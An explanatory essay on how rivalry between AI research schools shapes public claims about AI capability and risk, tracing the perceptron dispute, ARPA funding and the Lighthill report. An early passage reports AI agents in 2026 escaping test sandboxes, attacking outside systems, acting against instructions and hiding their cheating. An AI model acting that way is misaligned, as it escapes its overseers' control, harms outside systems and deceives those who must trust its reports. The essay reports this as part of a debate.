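# How rivalry between research schools shapes expert claims about AI capability and risk

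## What are the rival schools of AI research, and how can rivalry affect what the public hears?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on how to build an intelligent machine. Since the 1950s they have worked in separate schools, each with its own methods, and the schools have competed for grants, students and public attention. Journalists and lawmakers ask members of these schools what AI can do and how dangerous it is. These experts often have a stake in their answers, because the answers affect the standing of their own work.

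Members of one school can still disagree sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. LeCun was a postdoctoral fellow in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, at a time when few computer scientists thought neural networks promising (*Neural Net Worth*, Communications of the ACM). The three now disagree widely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and he replied that 10% was not unreasonable (董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). He has since joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*) and said in an interview that people might turn out to have been better off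 without the technology (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). LeCun said he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

In mid-2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. Neither Bengio nor LeCun denies this, but they interpret it differently. Bengio described them to the Security Council as uncontrolled agents that acted against instructions and tried to hide their cheating. LeCun said that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed the companies for leaky sandboxes, the environments meant to isolate software during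 testing.

### The schools

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word *paradigm* its present meaning in a 1962 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which he used it. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community holds in common, from theories and instruments to values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a celebrated solution to a problem that later researchers take as their model. Researchers use exemplars to find new problems and ways to solve them, and to judge new solutions. Their role in judging solutions matters most for expert testimony, because researchers trained on different exemplars may judge the same work differently. In AI, a paradigm or school is a set of methods, model problems and standards of success that a group of researchers shares.

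Kuhn argued that scientists make steady progress only once they commit to a paradigm, a set of shared assumptions they learn in training, so he did not regard loyalty to it as a vice. But this commitment also leads them to ignore awkward results, or explain them away, for as long as they can. Where a science has no consensus yet, competing schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, until one of them solves a shared problem so impressively that people leave the others to join it. Something like this happened in AI in 2012, when Hinton and two students won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, with a deep neural network that far outperformed its competitors. The older approach survived, however, and new schools have since formed among neural network researchers.

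In symbolic AI, the older approach, a programmer writes down facts and rules of inference as explicit symbols, and the machine works out what follows. Connectionism, the ancestor of deep learning, instead trains networks of simple connected units on examples. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) describes how researchers give the network sample inputs paired with the right outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network gets one wrong.

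Citation patterns show the division. For *Neurons spike back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières collected 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence and linked those of the 100 most cited authors who are often cited together. A community-detection algorithm split the authors into two cohesive clusters, which fits the paper's account of AI history as a long struggle between symbolic and connectionist researchers. The data end in February 2018, so they miss most of the divisions that matter now.

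The school that dominates today grew out of deep learning. Its members build large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions, reason and act. They expect larger networks, more data and more computing power to keep adding ability. LeCun voiced part of this idea at the time of the Turing Award, when he said that neural networks work "better and better" as people make them bigger. He has since become the best-known advocate of a rival approach, world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes in response to actions, and has founded a company to pursue it. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that AI which relies on the information it has learned does not understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need a completely new kind of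 system that predicts what comes next.

Other researchers doubt that neural networks alone will ever reason reliably, so they want hybrids that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Their most prominent spokesman is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models. The two camps overlap. A language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic is already a modest hybrid, so both camps can claim its successes.

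Two more communities study the harm that AI does or might do. AI safety researchers work mainly on the danger that advanced systems will escape human control or help people cause disasters. Much of their work concerns misalignment, which Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as discrimination and hateful content. When Hinton began warning about future AI in 2023, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that he was skipping over these harms "to worry about something farther off" (Fortune, 2023). Both communities compete for money and attention much as the schools of builders do, so anyone who asks about the builders' interests has to ask about theirs too.

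### How sociologists study scientific disputes

Controversy studies is the branch of the sociology of science that examines how disputes between scientists begin, develop and end. Its first rule is symmetry, which the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor formulated in the 1970s and which holds that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of cause. Symmetry rules out saying that the winners of an argument followed the evidence while the losers followed their ambitions. Anyone who attributes LeCun's calm to his company must therefore look just as hard for whatever Hinton and Bengio gain from alarm, and also ask what evidence persuaded each of the three.

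In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor said he asks for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. Critics have often taken the rule to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, but he rejected this reading, saying the rule makes sense only if some beliefs are true and others false. The rule is hard to follow. In this tradition, sociologists have failed if one side "captures" them and so makes them part of the debate, but the subtitle of *Captives of Controversy* calls the neutral researcher a myth.

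Interpretive flexibility is the extent to which competent people can read a result in different ways. Olazaran follows the sociologist Harry Collins in holding that it is unlimited in principle, because a determined critic can always question another instrument or assumption. Closure is the point at which people treat a dispute as settled, whether or not the evidence compelled it. Afterwards, the losers find it harder each year to get a hearing, since later researchers build on the winning view and forget that anyone contested it. Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, applied both ideas to solar physics and to the development of the bicycle, so the ideas apply to technologies as well as theories. Closed disputes can also reopen. Researchers settled the dispute over the perceptron, an early neural network, against such networks in the late 1960s and reopened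 it some twenty years later.

Collins drew his best-known argument from physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were poor. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains why repeating the experiment could not settle the question. Experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done one properly is to see whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether the waves are there, which is what the physicists were trying to find out. Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress.

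Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 no one else believed Weber, who had still not changed his mind when he died in 2000. Collins attributes the outcome partly to the negative results and partly to certain scientists who worked to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. His critics think he gives the evidence too little weight. According to an account in Nautilus, the results of Weber's opponents were far more credible than Weber's own. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, objects that the case is not at all typical. Physicists can usually calibrate an instrument by feeding it a substitute signal and seeing whether it responds, and they seldom disagree about whether the substitute is fair.

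Since 1981, Collins has held a narrower version of the thesis. He claims only that data do not settle a question in the short term, as long as some scientists are willing to argue, and he leaves open whether nature determines the answer in the long run. When detectors picked up gravitational waves in September 2015, he was convinced within days. The narrower version still matters for AI because governments and investors have to act in the short term.

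Tests of machine intelligence are circular in a similar way. To trust such a test, one must know that it picks out intelligent systems, which requires already knowing which systems are intelligent. If a language model does well on a test of reasoning, a believer in scale concludes that the model reasons, and a sceptic concludes that the test rewards memory. If the model does badly, the sceptic trusts the test and the believer finds fault with it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes this pattern for failures. Researchers who think of intelligence as one universal capacity tend to attribute a failure to engineering or to a lack of scale and data, while those who think of it as many separate capacities tend to see a fundamental mismatch. Calibrating the test on people first helps less than one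 might hope, because a question that requires reasoning from a person may require only recall from a model whose training data included the answer.

This circularity weakens where people can check an answer without any theory of intelligence. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and a user can see whether a program runs. In Seoul, LeCun described current AI as reproducing knowledge that people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software. Experts may still disagree about whether a machine needed intelligence to find a proof, but they have little room to dispute that it found one. People cannot check forecasts of catastrophe in a comparable way until the predicted date has passed.

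### Four routes from rivalry to public claims

Rivalry can affect what the public hears in four ways, and they differ in how much dishonesty they require. Most require none.

Selection shapes expert opinion before anyone speaks in public, because people join the school whose promise they already believe. Bengio told Communications of the ACM that neural networks appealed to him because they offered the prospect of a general account of intelligence that would also let people build intelligent machines. A poll of neural network researchers would therefore find high hopes for neural networks even if membership had never changed anyone's mind. Success then affects which researchers the public hears from. Hinton advised young scientists to follow their intuitions if they were good, and said that if they were bad, it made no difference what they did. Reporters collect this sort of advice from prizewinners,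 and seldom from researchers who spent decades following a bad intuition.

Researchers interpret results according to their school's assumptions. Large models improve along smooth curves as their developers add data and computing power. Oldenburg and colleagues note that some researchers take these curves as a sign that superintelligence is approaching, while others see them as improvement on particular tasks.

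Rivalry can affect what the public hears through incentives, because some claims bring more money and standing than others. A laboratory seeking investors gains when people believe its models are powerful, and the founder of a rival company gains when people believe those models are near their limit. But it is not always clear which claims an incentive favors. Bengio acknowledged to the Security Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt when AI companies warn about their own products. LeCun, who thinks the warnings are misguided, called them the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Anyone arguing from incentive needs some evidence of what a person gains by making a claim.

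Editors, broadcasters and audiences influence how far a claim spreads more than the experts themselves do, and some claims spread further than others regardless of merit. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and soon repeated the warning to the television presenter Anderson Cooper. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued the testimony about what people inside the companies think. But he complained that the media too rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from speculation.

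The four routes should leave different evidence. If selection is at work, people will have held their views before they joined a school. If incentives are at work, people's views should change after they change employer or funder. If amplification is at work, the views newspapers print should differ from those experts hold in general. Interpretation is the hardest to isolate, because outsiders may be unable to tell a sincere reading of the evidence from one shaped by loyalty to a school.

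Finding one of these traces does not show that the claim is false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Hinton staked his career on neural networks when, as he recalls, people thought he was "completely crazy" to work on them. He had every reason to want them to succeed, and they did. Kuhn, whose work inspired much of the sociology of science, rejected the idea that social and political forces always decide scientific disputes. He thought the side that solves problems better nearly always wins. Bengio was right to answer the suspicion of a marketing stunt by pointing to behaviour that many independent experts had validated, because that evidence does not depend on the companies' motives. Motives matter more when a listener has little to go on except the speaker's word. The speaker's interest is then a reason to give that word less weight, but not to believe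 the opposite.

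## Did competition for money decide the first dispute over neural networks?

In the 1960s two members of the symbolic school set out to show how little neural networks could do, and both later said that competition for research money was among their reasons. Their theorems are correct, but many people wrongly took them to refute neural networks in general, and most American AI researchers left the approach alone until the 1980s. Historians disagree about the role money played in this, and nearly all the witnesses belonged to one side or the other.

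### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first papers on the perceptron in 1958. His team then built a version called the Mark 1, which had a "retina" of 400 input points, 512 association units and eight output units. According to Olazaran, each association unit received signals over fixed connections from at most 40 points of the retina. An output unit multiplied each signal from the association units by an adjustable weight, added the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

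The machine learned by correcting its mistakes. A trainer showed it a pattern and compared its answer with the right one. If the answer was right, the weights stayed the same. Otherwise, the procedure raised the weights on the active connections to any output unit that had wrongly stayed off, and lowered them for any that had wrongly fired. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights sorts the patterns correctly, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a former schoolmate who became his chief opponent, did not believe the theorem at first. After accepting it, he began to worry about the tasks for which no such setting exists.

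The US Office of Naval Research funded Rosenblatt and announced its support at a press event in Washington in July 1958. He demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. It classified squares as being on the left or right of its field of view and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

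Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he also contributed to the publicity. The New York Times attributed to him the forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that his machine was capable of original ideas. His sponsors wanted coverage too. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant, told Olazaran that a government office needs press releases to keep public support.

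Symbolic researchers later got similar coverage. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Charles Rosen, whose robot appeared in the article, called much of it rubbish but was pleased with the notoriety it brought. Olazaran suspects the coverage also helped Rosen's group get funds.

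Rosenblatt was much more careful in his technical work. The perceptron judged two patterns alike if they covered much the same points on the retina. It could therefore tell left from right, but it did not recognise the squares as squares, and it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size scattered over both sides. In his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, he wrote that simple perceptrons could not recognise a square on one side of the retina after seeing squares only on the other. He complained of their excessive size, slow learning and dependence on a trainer, and he listed fifteen unsolved problems. The two he found most baffling were how to separate a figure from its background and how to recognise abstract relations, such as one shape lying inside another.

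### The simplest task that one layer cannot do

The smallest example of a task beyond a single layer of weights is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a unit gives the output 1 whenever w1x1 + w2x2 exceeds a threshold t. The four possible inputs then put four demands on the weights:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
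- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Since w1 and w2 are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t. So w1 + w2 must be greater than t, which contradicts the last demand. No weights satisfy all four demands, so no learning rule can find any. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square. The unit can only divide them with a straight line, and no straight line can separate one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other, as XOR requires.

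One extra unit between the inputs and the output, now called a hidden unit, solves the problem. In Olazaran's example network, the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. The inputs also reach the output unit directly, each with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
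|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain them in a review article. Hawkins noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. A person can choose the weights for XOR by hand, but training a large network requires working out which hidden units caused a wrong answer. Rosenblatt's rule works only for the last layer, where the right output is known.

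### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician, arrived at MIT in 1963 and began working with Minsky on a mathematical theory of the perceptron. They published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They assumed that each association unit could take input from only a small part of the retina, because a unit with input from all of it could do the whole job by itself. They then asked how much of the retina each unit would need input from for a perceptron to perform a given task.

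One task was parity, which means telling whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even. XOR is the parity problem for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point on the retina.

Another was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. This is a version of the problem of figure and background that had baffled Rosenblatt. The proof is easiest to follow for perceptrons whose association units each take input from only a small circle of the image. Some figures in two pieces become connected if either the left end or the right end is redrawn, but are still in two pieces if both are redrawn. The perceptron outputs "connected" when its weighted total is above zero. If the total for the original figure is s, redrawing the left end adds some amount a, and redrawing the right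 end adds some amount b. To classify these first three figures correctly, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0 and s + b > 0. Because no unit's circle covers both ends, the total for the fourth figure, with both ends redrawn, is s + a + b. This equals (s + a) + (s + b) − s, which must be above zero, so the perceptron misclassifies the fourth figure as connected. The contradiction is the same as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

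Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons whose units can each take input from anywhere on the retina, but only from a limited number of points. The number of points needed to judge connectedness grows with the size of the retina, and is many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. They added that an ordinary computer program could handle both tasks easily.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people cannot do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. The two sides accepted the same theorems but disagreed about whether they mattered. Olazaran points out that this defence was convenient, because network researchers did not much mind whether their machines resembled a brain when they worked well, but took comfort in people's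 similar failures when they did not.

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with several adjustable layers. They wrote that they saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron to carry over, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem. Olazaran reads the careful wording as insurance in case they were wrong, but it also accurately presented their judgement as a guess.

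Block objected that perceptron researchers had only ever seen the one-layer machine as a temporary step. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival neural network group at Stanford University, thought Minsky and Papert's mathematics was good but largely irrelevant, because his group had been working on more complicated networks. Both objections were fair, but neither man could train such networks reliably, so Block could answer Minsky and Papert's pessimism only with the promise of future results.

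### What the participants said about money

Olazaran interviewed people from both schools and from the Office of Naval Research in the United States in the autumn of 1989. Minsky told him that by 1965 the perceptron researchers were "trying to get money to build bigger machines", although their work did not seem to be going anywhere. He said that he and Papert tried to work out at that time what such machines could do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" behind their research. He wrote that they were driven partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use.

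Papert also insisted that most of their motivation was intellectual, and that more than half of the book reports what perceptrons can do. But he was writing after neural networks had become popular again, when he had some reason to play down his part in their decline. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that researchers published several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Minsky reportedly said in 1988 that he regretted the book's chilling effect. Both men's accounts of their influence changed with the standing of neural networks. The admission about funding deserves more trust than the rest because neither of them gained anything by making it.

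That evidence shows why Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons*, but not what effect the book had. Besides Rosenblatt's project, Olazaran follows two large American neural network groups, and both had given up before the book appeared. Widrow's group had spent years on networks with two adjustable layers. Their training procedure changed as few first-layer units as possible to get the right answer, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. It worked in small experiments, but they could not show that it would work in general. Widrow said that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In about 1965 he began to apply his single-layer training rule to antennas, where it worked very well, and others soon used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

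At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Rosen's group ran into the same problem with hidden layers. "Everybody was aware of that problem," Rosen recalled. As its funding ran out in the middle of the decade, the group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them the programming language of symbolic AI and started work on Shakey, the robot that later appeared in Life. That left Rosenblatt, who was still planning a perceptron that could see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

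Olazaran argues from this chronology that the book owed its reputation to the end of the dispute, rather than having caused that end. By 1969 the symbolic school had the large laboratories, most of the money and the best access to computers. With no strong group left to object, people read a set of theorems about single-layer perceptrons as proof that the whole approach was worthless. In a 1996 article, Olazaran again attributes this official reading to the rise of symbolic AI, including its system for allocating resources.

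Olazaran is right that the conclusion does not follow from the theorems. The book may still have mattered more than its date suggests, because Minsky had been making the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and several network researchers told Olazaran that these arguments had hurt them by the mid-1960s. But Olazaran also holds, as a matter of principle, that one side's technical superiority can never explain why a dispute closed, because closure determines which side was superior. He brought that assumption to the case, and his own interviews count against it, since Widrow knew without hearing it from a rival school that his two-layer networks would not train.

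### How much ARPA's money decided

Jon Guice, who also studied the dispute, thinks a funder, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), played the larger role. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than all other sponsors worldwide combined. MIT and Stanford received most of this money without having to compete for it in a formal review. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned there to run an ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group.

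Rosenblatt had no such patron. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosen's experience suggests that a connection with perceptrons did not help a group at ARPA. His group took a year and a half to two years to persuade the agency to fund their robot, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons. Once the group had switched research schools, ARPA supported them for six or seven years.

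In Europe, where ARPA presumably had much less influence, work on neural networks stayed relatively strong through the 1970s, and Hinton was among those who pursued it. This fits Guice's account, since the approach declined most where ARPA's preference mattered most. But the comparison is rough because, as Olazaran notes, the European researchers were mostly interested in the brain and psychology, so they could make progress without building a machine that outperformed a symbolic program.

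Rosenblatt also had trouble with funders for reasons unrelated to the rivalry. He had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. From about 1965, American science budgets grew more slowly and agencies wanted quicker practical returns, which Denicoff thought Rosenblatt did not offer. Defence agencies did see some possible uses for his machine. O'Connor (2022) uses declassified Central Intelligence Agency documents to connect the Mark 1 with early intelligence work on recognising features in images. But Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out.

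More money may not have helped neural network research. Yovits thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, and Denicoff doubted that large sums always make a difference. Both were officials in an office that chose not to provide the money, so they had an obvious reason to think so. But Liu, who has written a history of the controversy, agrees with them that neural networks died out in the 1960s because of technical limits to scaling.

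Papert, himself a critic of neural networks, supplies some evidence on the other side. He wrote that the best-known networks of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", to argue that fashion rather than technical progress had revived the field. But if he was right, the limits of early computers do not adequately explain the lost decade. Researchers in 1970 lacked a training method, and a larger field might have found one sooner.

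Competition for funding gave Minsky and Papert a reason to write their book, and ARPA's preferences probably help to explain why so few Americans returned to neural networks in the 1970s. But competition for funding does not explain why the work had already stalled.

### The dispute reopens

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which made a method called backpropagation widely known. The method compares a network's answer with the right one and works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly, including those that lead to hidden units, in the direction that reduces the error. This requires units whose output changes gradually. The units of the 1960s were either on or off, so a slight change to a weight usually had no effect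 and didn't show which direction would reduce the error.

Liu gives four reasons why researchers resisted backpropagation for twenty years, and lack of money is not among them. The reasons are their belief that neurons fire in an all-or-nothing way, their aim of building logic circuits, the fear that training would get stuck in a mediocre solution, and bad luck.

The new method could train the kind of network that Minsky and Papert had judged sterile. In one demonstration in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a network learned XOR. Papert was unimpressed because it needed 2,232 training cycles to learn a task with four cases. He observed that a believer could take the result as proof that neural networks were alive, and a doubter could reply that they were only just alive.

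Papert and Minsky then made a second forecast. In a chapter added to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they suggested that the revival of neural networks might be "built on quicksand", because its advocates had tested their networks only on toy problems and had no theory to show that the results would hold at a realistic size. Papert wrote that networks "scale very badly". He and Minsky had proved that in certain situations, learning several tasks together in one perceptron can be harder than learning each separately, by an arbitrarily large factor. It was reasonable to ask for evidence that the new networks would not have the same problem, and little existed at the time. But their forecast was wrong. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights, and their developers improved them largely by making them bigger.

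Loyalty to the symbolic school cannot fully explain this mistake. In the same essay, Papert also criticised symbolic researchers for believing that a single mechanism could account for all intelligence, and he expected neither school to win. By then, though, his and Minsky's reputations had been tied to their doubts about neural networks for twenty years.

### How the winners told the story

Each school wrote the history of the dispute while it was ahead. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited the first important collection of AI papers and left neural networks out. They acknowledged this bias and justified it by saying that progress in the rival approach was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. This was weak evidence, because the competitors had recently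 lost their funding.

After 1986 neural network researchers told their own version of the dispute. Papert retold it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, a natural one based on the brain and an artificial one based on computer programs. The artificial sister grows jealous over the research funds of "Lord DARPA" (the agency's later name) and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the natural one. They come back with the heart of a pig. Papert was mocking the story, but he conceded an important part of it when he wrote that *Perceptrons* misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the neural network approach. By 1988 the agency had changed its mind and was preparing two-year seed grants for neural networks, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*.

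The fairy tale suits the new winners because it blames the lost years on a murder rather than on a training problem they had been unable to solve. Popular accounts have exaggerated further. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) surveys how common the official history remains in writing about AI, including the belief that *Perceptrons* caused an "AI winter" in which research stopped for a decade and a half. Research in the field as a whole did not stop. Communications of the ACM reports that membership in the American computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978.

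This hindsight affects even citation data to some extent. The two clusters that Cardon, Cointet and Mazières found are based partly on decades of papers by people who already knew how the dispute had turned out and cited their own school's predecessors, so the map is better evidence that the division lasted than of how it looked in 1970.

An official or student who asked in 1970 whether neural networks had a future would probably have heard that two MIT mathematicians had proved they did not. Minsky and Papert had proved something narrower and added a guess about the networks their proof did not cover. The guess happened to favour their side in the competition for funds. They labelled it as a guess in the book, but few people outside the field could follow the mathematics well enough to see where the proof ended. Most of the specialists who could have told them had moved on to work on antennas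 and robots.

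## How did funding bodies judge AI when its schools disagreed?

Officials who fund AI research can seldom judge it themselves, and the people who can judge it usually belong to one of the competing schools. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, British and American funders looked for independent verdicts. They tried a committee of experts, a distinguished scientist from another field, and finally numerically scored contests. Someone still had to decide what counted as success, and that decision favoured some schools over others.

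### An outsider's verdict on British AI

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The two main centres, at the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex, also wanted money for expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for a report from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was famous for his work on fluid flow and had never worked on AI. Lighthill finished it in July 1972 and described it as the personal view of a lay person after two months of reading and correspondence. The council published it with replies from four scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

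Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading typed characters or packing containers.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, tests theories of the brain and mind by building models of them.
- Category B, which he called both "building robots" and a bridge between the other two, produces programs and devices that mimic human abilities without doing useful work. A program that plays chess or moves blocks on an imaginary table counts as a robot in this sense.

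In his 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill wrote that advanced automation and computer-based research on the central nervous system had achieved less than their founders hoped, but that both had clear aims and some respectable results. He thought that the work meant to bridge them, mainly building robots, could be justified only if it helped the other two, and that it had mostly failed to. Since nothing else held the field together, he doubted that AI was a single subject, and he expected it to split up over the next 25 years.

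His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying every possible sequence of actions has to examine n^r sequences, where n is the number of options at each step and r is the number of steps. With ten options, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer that checks a million sequences a second finishes the six-step search in one second but needs more than eleven days for the twelve-step one. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Extra knowledge makes the problem worse if it adds options, because going from ten options to twenty multiplies the number of six-step sequences by 64.

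Researchers avoid most of this searching with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for which options to ignore. If a heuristic keeps only three of the ten options at each step, the twelve-step search shrinks to 531,441 sequences and takes about half a second, although the program may miss the best answer. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but objected that people had to supply them. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur, and he credited the programmers, who had supplied the rules for evaluating a position. He concluded that programs did well only when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

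One recent success counted against this argument. Terry Winograd of MIT had written a program that could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English. Lighthill admired it and reported that it had revived many researchers' optimism. But the program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to much wider subjects.

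John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would go. Sutherland was right, because the arithmetic rules out searching every possibility but doesn't show how good a selective method might become. Lighthill had made a correct calculation and then guessed about methods it did not cover, much as Minsky and Papert had done with their theorems about the perceptron.

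McCarthy mainly objected that the three categories left out AI's own scientific aim of studying how any problem solver, whether animal, human or machine, can represent and use information. If category B had this aim, its work did not need to be justified by its usefulness to A and C. Sutherland agreed, and proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and those theories, rather than the tunnels, connect aircraft design with the study of birds. The categories were also hard to apply. Michie complained that Lighthill had put computer chess in B, while McCarthy thought he had put it in A.

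Lighthill also tentatively suggested that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that scientists' unconscious motives have no bearing on the scientific value of their work. The same reasoning applies to arguments about Lighthill's own motives.

McCarthy criticized some of his colleagues' work. He wrote that many AI papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he wished the inventors of general-purpose schemes would express their hopes more cautiously. He thought AI had been "only moderately successful".

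### Where Lighthill's standard came from

Lighthill belonged to no school of AI, but he had firm views about what research was for. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar argues from Lighthill's papers that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he once delayed an important paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He applied the same principle to AI when he predicted that each branch would succeed to the extent that it worked closely with its field of application, so research with no outside user was bound to do badly by his standard.

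Agar also shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, connects the steer with the council's apparent worries about the cost of American computers, which gave it a reason to want a discouraging answer. Lighthill's lifelong preference for applied work is enough to explain much of what he concluded, and the steer does not prove that he wrote what Flowers wanted. But because of the steer, agreement between the report and the council's wishes is weak evidence that either was right.

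Michie objected to the procedure as well. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), he points out that the council's own computing committee had already reviewed the field and recommended more support for machine intelligence. By his account, Flowers read a draft of this review and then privately commissioned Lighthill, whose report displaced it. Michie also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, although Lighthill listed them among the people whose work or comments he had drawn on.

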